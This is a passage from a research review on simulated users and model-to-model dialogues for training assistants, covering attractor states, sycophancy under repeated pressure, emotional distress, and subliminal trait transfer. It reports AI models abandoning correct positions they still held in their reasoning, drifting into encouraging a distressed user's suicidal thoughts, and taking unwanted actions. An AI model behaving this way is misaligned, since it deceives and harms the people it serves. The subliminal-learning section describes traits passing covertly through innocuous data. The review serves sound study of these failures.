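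Swapping one simulator model for another can add little variety. In 30 per cent of the comparisons between two simulators, Mehri and colleagues found a difference below 0.10, much smaller than the distance from either to real users. Mixing two simulators that behave differently helped a little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together reached 0.226 on coding. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before its post-training than after it. This fits the suspicion that training a model to be a good assistant helps make it unconvincing as a user.

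### Telling a simulator to be difficult

Developers can instruct simulated users to be less pleasant, but the results are erratic. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent among real users. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, although real users had expressed uncertainty in only 6 per cent of turns. Emotion words, which the prompt was meant to increase, fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The realism index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

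Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, describe two failures. One is that a simulated user writes like an assistant when it has no instructions about style. They gave GPT-4o the goals of 600 real WildChat conversations and had a judge model compare each result with the original. The simulated and real users matched in technical knowledge in 93.3 per cent of cases, but in writing style in only 6.2 per cent and in temperament in 7.2 per cent. Matches in pacing and in how they shared information were about as rare.

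The other failure is exaggeration. Some τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to behave, for example "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions such as "*sobbing*". With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages more than doubled in length, from 514 characters to 1,218, and its rate of frustration words rose from 2.1 to 16.7 per cent. GPT-4o hardly reacted. It wrote "I'm really upset right now", and its rate of frustration words rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent.

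The apparent size of the exaggeration depends on how it is measured. Using a different word list, Zhou and colleagues found emotion words in only 1.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's turns on tasks from the same benchmark. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with and without the instructions, not with people who had received the same instructions. Still, real customers don't type "*sobbing*" to an airline. Prompted hostility is therefore likely to be either missing or exaggerated, depending on which model plays the user. Neither prepares a student model well for someone who shows annoyance by writing "Wrong reservation" a second time.

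Examples from real people make simulated users more realistic than adjectives do. Zhu and colleagues built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, each with up to 15 instructions about a real user's habits and, where possible, quotations showing how strong each habit was. For example, one instruction is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, and it includes the quotation "share 10 more". With these profiles, the average match across the four measures of manner rose from 6.9 to 33.3 per cent. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar result from SimulatorArena, a 2025 study of 909 mathematics and writing conversations, in which simulators with user profiles came closer to human ratings of the assistants.

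However, giving a simulated user a realistic manner can interfere with its task. In one airline scenario, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When given a hesitant person's profile, the simulator agreed to cancel at the first attempt. In a dataset meant to teach an assistant to hold its position, that conversation would contain no pressure.

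*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automated search for better instructions for simulated users. A program wrote ten personas for each task, and simulated users acted them out. A classifier estimated how human each conversation looked, using 19 features close to those of Zhou and colleagues, and a second score rewarded personas that covered the range of real users. A language model then revised the program, and the cycle repeated. The successful programs gave concrete directions, such as answering only one requested question at a time, instead of words like "terse". On the shopping tasks, the score for matching people's reactions to errors rose from 23.3 to 76.4, close to the 82.2 of real customers.

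The search targeted features of this kind, which partly explains the improvement. Better evidence comes from sixteen annotators who did not know which users were real. They judged the new simulated users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, about as often as they did real people, compared with 46.5 per cent for the default simulator. The search found impatient and sceptical users even when its starting personas were all polite and trusting. But it needs real conversations from the same field as a target, and developers often use simulation because they have none.

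### Simulators trained on real users' messages

Instead of giving the simulator better instructions, developers can train it on what users wrote. UserLM, an eight-billion-parameter model, was trained to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, its reactions to the assistant came closest to those of real users. To match theirs, 6.7 per cent of its feedback would have to change category, compared with 25 to 45 per cent for the prompted models. It also led on writing in the comparison by Mehri and colleagues. But both studies took their real conversations from WildChat, so they tested UserLM partly on its own training data.

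UserLM did badly on the customer-service tasks, scoring 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the prompted models. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it used markers of certainty in 10.6 per cent of its turns, against 1.0 per cent for people. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to realism. A simulator's realism score on one kind of conversation is evidently a poor guide to its realism on another. HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to simulate people, came last of the 31 on the customer-service tasks with 46.9, but in the other study it was practically level with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the closest simulator on coding.

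Training on real users should also teach a simulator their rudeness, but there is little direct evidence of this. UserLM scored 80.0 for its reactions to errors on the customer-service tasks, the third-best of 31 results, but that score combines accusations with emotion words and changes of approach. The settings people use to run the model also limit what it can say. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* followed the advice of UserLM's makers and blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, and discarded messages longer than 25 words. These rules keep the model from sounding like an assistant, but the first-word rule also keeps it from opening a message with "You got that wrong".

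Developers usually clean the training data as well. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tuned its simulators on versions of WildChat that left out conversations automatic filters had flagged as toxic. In the larger version, the filters had removed 1.54 million conversations and left 3.2 million. Zeng and colleagues found in a similar dataset that such filters mostly catch requests for toxic text about somebody else. Ordinary rudeness towards the assistant therefore probably stays in the data, while some of the worst abuse is removed.

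If the user's turns are masked in training, a ruder simulator does not teach the student to write insults. But if the teacher grovels when insulted, a ruder simulator will add more examples of grovelling to the data. In self-play, though, the same model writes both sides, so a developer who tunes it on rude users' messages also tunes the assistant on them.

### Training assistants with each kind of user

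*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* tested what all this does to an assistant. It trained several from the same initial model, with the same judges and the same method, and changed only the simulated user. It treats the user as the transition function of a reinforcement learning problem, the rule that decides which situation follows each action:

$$o_{t+1} = (o_t, a_t, u_{t+1}), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim p_U(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t)$$

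Here $o_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's message $u_t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $z$ is what the user wants, which the assistant cannot see. Suppose an assistant sends a user a draft blog post. A role-played user may nearly always praise it and ask for a conclusion, while real people might write "shorter", change the subject or paste in a paragraph of their own. An assistant that trains only with role-played users like this one practises only a small part of the range of conversations it will later have.

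The simulators in the main comparison were based on Qwen2.5-14B, and the assistants on the three-billion-parameter version of the same model. During training, two judge models scored each finished conversation. Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

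The assistant trained with role-played users won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with a simulator tuned on real messages won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent of its comparisons with the role-play assistant.

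The study tested more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which an assistant writes the last reply and judge models mark it against a checklist:

| Simulated user during training | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
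| The same with a random persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Personas narrowed the gap but did not close it, and neither did a larger role-playing model. Replacing Qwen2.5-14B with the newer Qwen3-32B raised the persona version's win rate only from 61.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Tuned simulators improved with size, from 67.9 per cent at seven billion parameters to 75.0 per cent at 32 billion. This is probably because a tuned model gets better at imitating real users as it grows, while a role-playing model only becomes more fluent.

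In the comparison tested with people, the tuned simulator took over after a real first message, while the role-played user wrote its own opening, so some of the tuned simulator's advantage could come from better openings. Better openings probably don't explain all of it, because on WildBench the assistant trained with the tuned simulator also won 60.0 per cent of its comparisons with the one whose role-played users started from real messages. But WildBench is biased too, since its conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data.

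Developers who tested the role-play assistant only with the simulator used to train it would have missed the problem. With a role-played user, that assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 and the other assistant scored 88.7. With the tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The study also compared the second assistant with one trained on role-play that followed real first messages, and the gap between those two grew as conversations with the tuned simulator got longer.

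These results come from small assistants trained with reinforcement learning, in which the assistant's own replies shape what the user writes next. In SFT on fixed dialogues the student only copies, so it cannot learn to exploit a simulator's habits in the same way, though it still sees the same narrow range of users. The win rates also measure overall preference, not whether either assistant became more sycophantic or how it would answer an insult. One participant liked the better assistant's replies because they felt "more personal and natural", but a flattering reply could be preferred for that reason as easily as an attentive one.

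*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* comes closer to the usual way of training on model-written dialogues. It fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on successful customer-service conversations. One version learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from an equal amount of data that included the more realistic personas. Thirty-six people then held 239 conversations with the two agents. The agent trained with the realistic personas completed 36.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29.5 per cent for the other, and took unwanted actions in 10.2 per cent of its conversations, compared with 18.6 per cent.

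If the conversations were split about evenly, chance could easily produce a difference in success of that size. An analysis that compared similar tasks found a larger effect, roughly a doubling of the odds of success. The drop in unwanted actions is more interesting for sycophancy, because an agent that acts before the customer agrees was probably trained on too many customers who agree to everything. But the study did not test that explanation. Training also kept only the conversations in which the agent succeeded, so the student's data left out any realistic users with whom the teacher had failed.

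## How conversations between models drift towards flattery, escalation or hostility

A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, but its replies can become more flattering, emotional or extreme. Each message depends on the ones before it, so a slightly excessive reply can lead to a more excessive one. A developer who trains on the transcript may therefore be training on behaviour that the model rarely shows in a first reply.

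A toy calculation with invented numbers shows when such an excess levels off and when it takes over. Let $I_t$ be the intensity of some tendency, such as praise, at turn $t$:

$$I_{t+1} = a I_t + b$$

Each turn multiplies the current intensity by $a$ and adds a fixed amount $b$. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, the intensity settles at 5, because $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$, whether the conversation starts calm or heated. With $a = 1.1$ and the same $b$, it grows without limit. Starting from zero, the intensity after three turns is 2.4 with $a = 0.8$ and 3.3 with $a = 1.1$, a difference that a rough scale could easily miss. After 20 turns, the values are 4.9 and 57.

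The factor for a whole exchange is the user's factor times the assistant's. An assistant with a factor of 0.8 can steady a user with a factor of 1.1, since the product is 0.88, but not a user with a factor of 1.3, since the product is then 1.04. In self-play both speakers have the same factor unless their instructions make them behave differently, so a model that slightly intensifies whatever it reads has no calmer partner to offset this.

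### Where a model's conversations with itself end

An attractor is a region of style or behaviour in which a model's long conversations tend to end, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one speaker supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In some debates a model debated itself (self-play), and in others two different models debated each other. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers, and subtracted the average for the topic. The self-play debates all started in roughly the same region, but over the following turns each model's debates moved towards a region of their own.

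To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping computed a score for each model $A$:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

$W(A)$ is the average squared distance of the model's final replies from their own centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply by $A$ and one by $B$. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron 3 Nano to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula cannot give a lower one. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each set, so for the nearest model $B$

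$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two centres. Two models with identical final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the regions are separate.

Two checks are more convincing. When both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", the conversations still separated by model, so the attractors do not depend on telling the speakers to disagree. Ko and Geiping also repeated some debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places. The evidence for both checks is mainly a plot of the conversations' paths.

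In the mixed pairs, the two models usually moved towards each other. Across 17 pairings, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68 per cent of the distance, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. The movement was often unequal. On a scale from 0 (the model stayed at its own self-play endpoint) to 1 (it reached its partner's), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27, Gemini Flash 0.54 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano comes from a single partner, and chance inflates all three. If one self-play debate ends somewhere unusual by chance, the model's next debate will probably end closer to the average, which looks like movement towards the partner.

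These attractors differ mostly in style, and much of that difference is harmless. A judge model scored the debates for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself (0.33, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5). Grok rebutted its opponent most often and had the highest score for negativity (0.31). Nemotron agreed readily and forcefully. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level of support for the statement and stayed there, so opinions did not keep hardening.

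However, flattery spread from one model to another. Models flattered more when they debated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than when they debated themselves. A developer who uses one of these three models to play the user should expect more flattery in the assistant's turns as well.

### The "spiritual bliss" ending

The best-known attractor appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on its tests of the model. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely and write in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.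 Anthropic gives no percentage for "most". The figure of 90 to 100 per cent applies only to the turn towards consciousness, although Ko and Geiping apply 90 per cent to the whole progression.

The language became extreme. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" 54 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In a representative conversation, one instance began by suggesting that the two compare their experiences as AI models. Midway, it wrote that its partner's description of their dialogue "brings tears to metaphorical eyes". By the end, they were sending each other stage directions that described stillness.

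This is both flattery and escalation, since each instance praises its partner's last message and answers it in a grander tone. Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, that each speaker reflects the other's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, which would be a factor above 1 in the toy calculation. But they also call the phenomenon poorly understood, and Anthropic says it arose without any training meant to produce it.

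How much of this reaches a dataset depends largely on when the conversations stop. When Anthropic let the instances end their conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they typically hadn't reached the mystical phase. A collection of short self-play dialogues from this model would therefore include the long thanks but not the silence or Sanskrit, and a reader checking it for strange endings might find nothing wrong.

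Conversations in which the model has a task reach this ending less often, but some still do. Anthropic also ran automated tests in which the model had a specific role or assignment, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13 per cent of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The model began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

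### Losing the instructions and losing the assistant

A model can also drift out of the role it was given. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They ran 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model that is now very old. Each copy had its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. For example, one might be told to reply only in French and the other to be joyful about everything. To test whether the copy playing the assistant still followed its prompt, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question and checked the new answer with a short program.

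Within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself playing the user, the assistant had drifted well away from its own system prompt and begun to follow the user's, which it could pick up only from the user's messages. The assistant still drifted from its own prompt when the user had none. If the simulated user were instructed to be furious, the same process could make the assistant more heated too, but this is a guess, because the study's prompts concerned things such as languages, characters and answer formats.

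Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that drift comes from the model's attention mechanism, which gives every earlier token a weight when the model predicts the next one. In a smaller model from the same family, the total weight on the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their evidence shows that this drop and the drift happen together, but doesn't establish that fading attention causes all of the drift. Fading attention also would not explain why Claude Opus 4 ended in mysticism instead of just becoming less consistent.

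A more recent account concerns the character that a model plays. Developers train a chat model to write as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a poet, a ghost or a narcissist. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the activations of three open models, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They asked each model to play 275 roles and answer the same questions in every role, then averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's ordinary behaviour minus the average over the roles that it played fully:

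$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The position of a reply's activations along the axis $v$ shows how close the model is to its usual character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The axis is also present in models without assistant training, where it separates consultants and coaches from more spiritual figures.

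Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations about the model's own nature, and conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, moved them away from it. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range, the reply was no longer harmful.

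The mystical style and the effect of talking about a model's own nature both fit what happened in the Claude conversations. But Lu and colleagues measured the axis only in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so this doesn't prove that the same mechanism was at work in Claude. Their result does suggest that the topics developers choose for self-play affect how much drift the data will contain. Dialogues about spreadsheets are a safer source than dialogues about loneliness, though a student model trained only on spreadsheet dialogues would get no practice in talking about loneliness.

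### Sycophancy under repeated pressure

Flattery between two agreeable speakers needs no conflict. Sycophancy tests study a different kind of conversation, in which the simulated user is wrong and keeps insisting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user who believed something false and never conceded. The user had up to 25 turns and a menu of 24 tactics, from appeals to pity to plain contradiction, and wrote each challenge in response to the assistant's last reply. There were 100 questions with a false factual premise, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. A judge counted a collapse only if the assistant stated the false belief as a general truth in its own words. The percentages are cumulative:

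| Assistant | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include between two and eight questions per model that the assistant got wrong before any pressure was applied. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the user and the judge, so its own results come from dialogues it held with itself and then judged. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, whose preference data contained hardly any disagreement, was wrong at the start on 37 of the false premises and had given in or been wrong on 90 by turn 25. Its results are hard to compare with the others because it was given only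 the last ten turns.

Pulipaka and colleagues built their benchmark from conversations of five user messages and five replies, which are shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights. Their simulated users had a personal history and a reason to want a particular answer, and they adapted to what the assistant said. Eight current models failed between 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. The most common failure was abandoning a supported position under pressure. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a test model fail, kept that one.

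#### More chances to fail, or a weaker assistant?

The share of conversations in which an assistant has collapsed can rise with conversation length even if the assistant is no more likely to give in at later turns. SPINE stopped each conversation at the first collapse and counted it as collapsed from then on, so its cumulative figures could never fall. An assistant with a fixed 5 per cent chance of giving in at each turn would collapse in 23 per cent of conversations by turn 5 and in 72 per cent by turn 25.

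The published rates allow a rough check of whether models become easier to push as an argument goes on. Of the conversations still going at the start of each block of five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in during that block in 25, 27, 15, 11 and 17 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 42, 34, 21, 7 and 7 per cent. Neither became steadily easier to push, but the later blocks contain only the questions on which the assistant had held out so far, which could hide some weakening. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in on 51 per cent of the questions in the first block and 86 per cent of the remaining ones in the second.

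Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, and they conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But 80 per cent would come after the first reply even if failures were equally common in all five. The increase is real but smaller than it first appears. Part of it follows from the scenarios, in which the user starts pressing only after seeing an answer.

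This distinction matters less for making training data than for understanding the assistant. A long dialogue is more likely to contain a concession, whichever process produced it. Unlike a dialogue in SPINE, an ordinary one continues after the concession, and its later turns build on the false claim.

#### What kind of pressure works

The user does not have to be forceful for a conversation to drift. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on multiple-choice questions from two medical exams and a set of published clinical cases. The assistant first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. They then sent a fixed message that offered another wrong answer and the choice to stick or switch, and repeated this until no wrong answers were left. The message contained no argument and no sign of what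 the user believed.

Across 17 models, the share of questions on which the assistant chose the correct answer and kept it to the end averaged 13.5 to 17.3 percentage points below its accuracy when it saw all the options at once. The drop differed greatly between models. GPT-5.2 lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 29.4, and Qwen 3 32B fell from 70.2 to 5.9 per cent on one exam.

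The models did worse when the right answer was missing and they had to stick with "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept that answer to the end on 49 to 70 per cent of the questions, depending on the dataset, and the average model on 20 to 25 per cent. Guo and colleagues report this as a fall of 32 to 37 points. However, they measure the fall from accuracy in the first experiment, not from how often models chose "none of the above" when they saw all the options together, so its size is unreliable.

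Because changing an answer is sometimes right, Guo and colleagues also measured how often a model that had chosen "none of the above" switched to a correct suggestion and how often to a wrong one. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 93 per cent of the correct suggestions and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47 per cent of each. The researchers connect this blind switching with sycophancy, but accepting about half of both kinds looks more like random choice than deference to the user.

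Arguments sway assistants' stated opinions more than questions do. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in conversations with simulated users on 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. The user either repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion or argued one side for five turns without asking. They counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its final position followed whichever side the user took. The median assistant did this on 50 per cent of topics when the user asked questions and on 79 per cent when the user argued. Following an argument may be reasonable on a question such as euthanasia, but agreeing with each side in turn is harder to excuse, particularly on the topics with a scientific consensus, such as vaccine safety.

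Emotional appeals seem to weaken an assistant's position more often than arguments do. Tang and colleagues found that the position weakened after 44.3 per cent of emotional appeals, 20.0 per cent of faulty logical arguments and 21.6 per cent of plain contradictions. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the assistant was already wavering. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, this adaptive user produced a 50 per cent collapse rate by turn 5, compared with 20 per cent for fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark. Using a weaker model as the simulated user lowered the collapse rate at turn 25 from 92 to 75 per cent. A developer who improves the simulated user but not the assistant could therefore end up with more sycophantic training data.

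The assistant often gives in even when its reasoning still contains the correct position. Some of the tested models write out their reasoning before they reply. When these models gave in, Tang and colleagues found the correct position in the reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. If a developer removes the reasoning before training, as is necessary for a student model that answers directly, the dialogue contains the concession but not the objection.

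#### Empathy is not yielding

A test can exaggerate drift by counting kindness as giving in to the user, so Pulipaka and colleagues score the two separately. They criticise an earlier benchmark, *ELEPHANT*, for scoring acknowledgement of feelings as part of sycophancy, and another, *SycEval*, for treating every changed answer as a failure, even when the user had given a good reason to change it. In their own tests, no model failed by refusing to update on new evidence.

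When the same researchers gave the eight models a system prompt that put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in every one. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from failing 64.4 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios to 7.4 per cent. But in the 110 scenarios about responding to what a user had shared, its failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent, mostly because it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in those scenarios rose from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent.

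A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of this side effect. It lowered Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 per cent and did not increase coldness in any of the four models tested. The researchers had tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a teacher's dialogues can become less sycophantic without becoming cold, and that a developer who scored them only for sycophancy would have preferred the colder version.

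### Distress and hostility

Repeated criticism can also lead to emotional replies. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. The tasks included unsolvable number puzzles, factual questions and real requests from WildChat. Most of the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. A second judge rescored 260 replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the first judge's.

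Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, averaged 1.5 for negative emotion on its first answer to the unsolvable puzzles and 5.5 by its eighth. More than 70 per cent of these eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher, the threshold for strong negative emotion. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. One Gemma reply that scored 6 included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Replies at the top of the scale broke down into capital letters and repeated symbols. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent but apologised for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

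These conversations are not quite cases of two speakers escalating each other, because the user kept sending the same kind of message. The user's rejections and the model's increasingly desperate replies both accumulated in the context, and the experiment does not separate their effects. A further test suggests that the model's own words matter. Soligo and colleagues took very frustrated replies, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had several models continue them. No model consistently calmed down. Even a version of Gemma that they had trained to stay calm scored 5 or higher in 38 per cent of its continuations.

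Training after pretraining seems to explain much of the difference between model families. In one experiment, models continued the opening of a reply in which no emotion had yet appeared. The finished Gemma model expressed strong frustration in 6 per cent of its continuations, and the version with only pretraining did so in 2 per cent. The finished Qwen and Olmo models never did. So a teacher model's tendency to become distressed is not fixed by learning from human text, though this experiment does not show which part of Gemma's training increased it.

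Models rarely express distress when people are not provoking them. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early testers and an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4 and found signs of distress in 0.55 per cent. The most common cause was persistent requests for harmful or graphic content. Another was failed technical tasks, often with an increasingly frustrated user.

The model directs almost all of this emotion at itself, so it is a poor guide to hostility. None of these studies counts how often an assistant insults the other speaker, and there is much less evidence on hostility than on sycophancy. Soligo and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they also had a second model try to provoke negative emotions through threats and dismissal. Gemma had the highest scores for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. Ko and Geiping measured Grok's negativity in debates,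 where an argument can be negative without being abusive.

The individual transcripts suggest that models apologise or withdraw more than they retaliate. Gemini Flash eventually said, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages". In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user called Claude Opus 4 worthless and stupid. The model apologised, asked what had gone wrong and, after a second round of insults, politely ended the conversation. A few transcripts cannot establish how often assistants answer abuse with abuse, but they suggest that a search for insults would miss another risk. A developer who filtered Gemma's dialogues for hostile language would keep most of the self-abasement, and one who trained only on the final turn of each conversation would be training on the replies where it was strongest.

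## How a student model picks up traits from supervised fine-tuning

A student model trained on flattering replies learns to flatter people in similar conversations because fine-tuning trains it to imitate those replies. It is harder to explain why a student sometimes shows a trait in situations its training data never covered, or after a developer has removed every example that visibly contained the trait.

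Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a student model shows these traits after SFT. The data may still contain mild examples that a filter misses, such as an assistant that calls every question a good one, and the student may generalise from them to stronger flattery. The teacher's wording may carry hidden statistical signals unrelated to the subject. The student may imitate a character who would plausibly have written all the answers, including that character's other habits. The choice of prompts may matter more than the answers. For example, if no prompt includes repeated criticism, the student may not learn how to react to it. Or the model may have acquired the habit in pretraining and kept it through SFT.

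If a student's trait comes from mild examples, hidden signals or an implied character in the training responses, it should change when a different model answers the same training prompts. The trait should stay if it comes from the prompts or pretraining.

### Warm examples and sycophantic students

SFT can make a model more sycophantic even when the developer only wants to change its style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that five models became less reliable and more sycophantic after being fine-tuned to write more warmly. Warmth often includes mild approval of the user, so the models may have generalised from mild approval in the training examples to broader sycophancy.

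*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) asks whether warmth itself makes models less factual and reliable. The training might instead have taught the models to be warm whatever the user says, or the extra fine-tuning might have shifted their behaviour more generally. If unconditional warmth is the cause, a developer could keep the warm dialogues and add some in which a warm assistant disagrees. That would not help if any further fine-tuning has the same effect.

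### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, it came to prefer owls too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent.

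The effect appears mainly when teacher and student have a shared initialisation, meaning that both start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this condition with two directions in the model's activations:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

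$h_0$ is the original model's activations, $h_1$ is the student's, $x$ is a prompt, and $s$ is the system prompt, which either describes the trait or is neutral. So $v_{\text{teacher}}$ is the average shift caused by the instruction to love owls, and $v_{\text{student}}$ is the average shift caused by fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for owls.

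On this account, the shift towards owls also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student built on the same model can learn to reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls along a different direction, so training on the numbers doesn't move it towards owls. The explanation is incomplete, since undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the acquired preference but not all.

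Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Both studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

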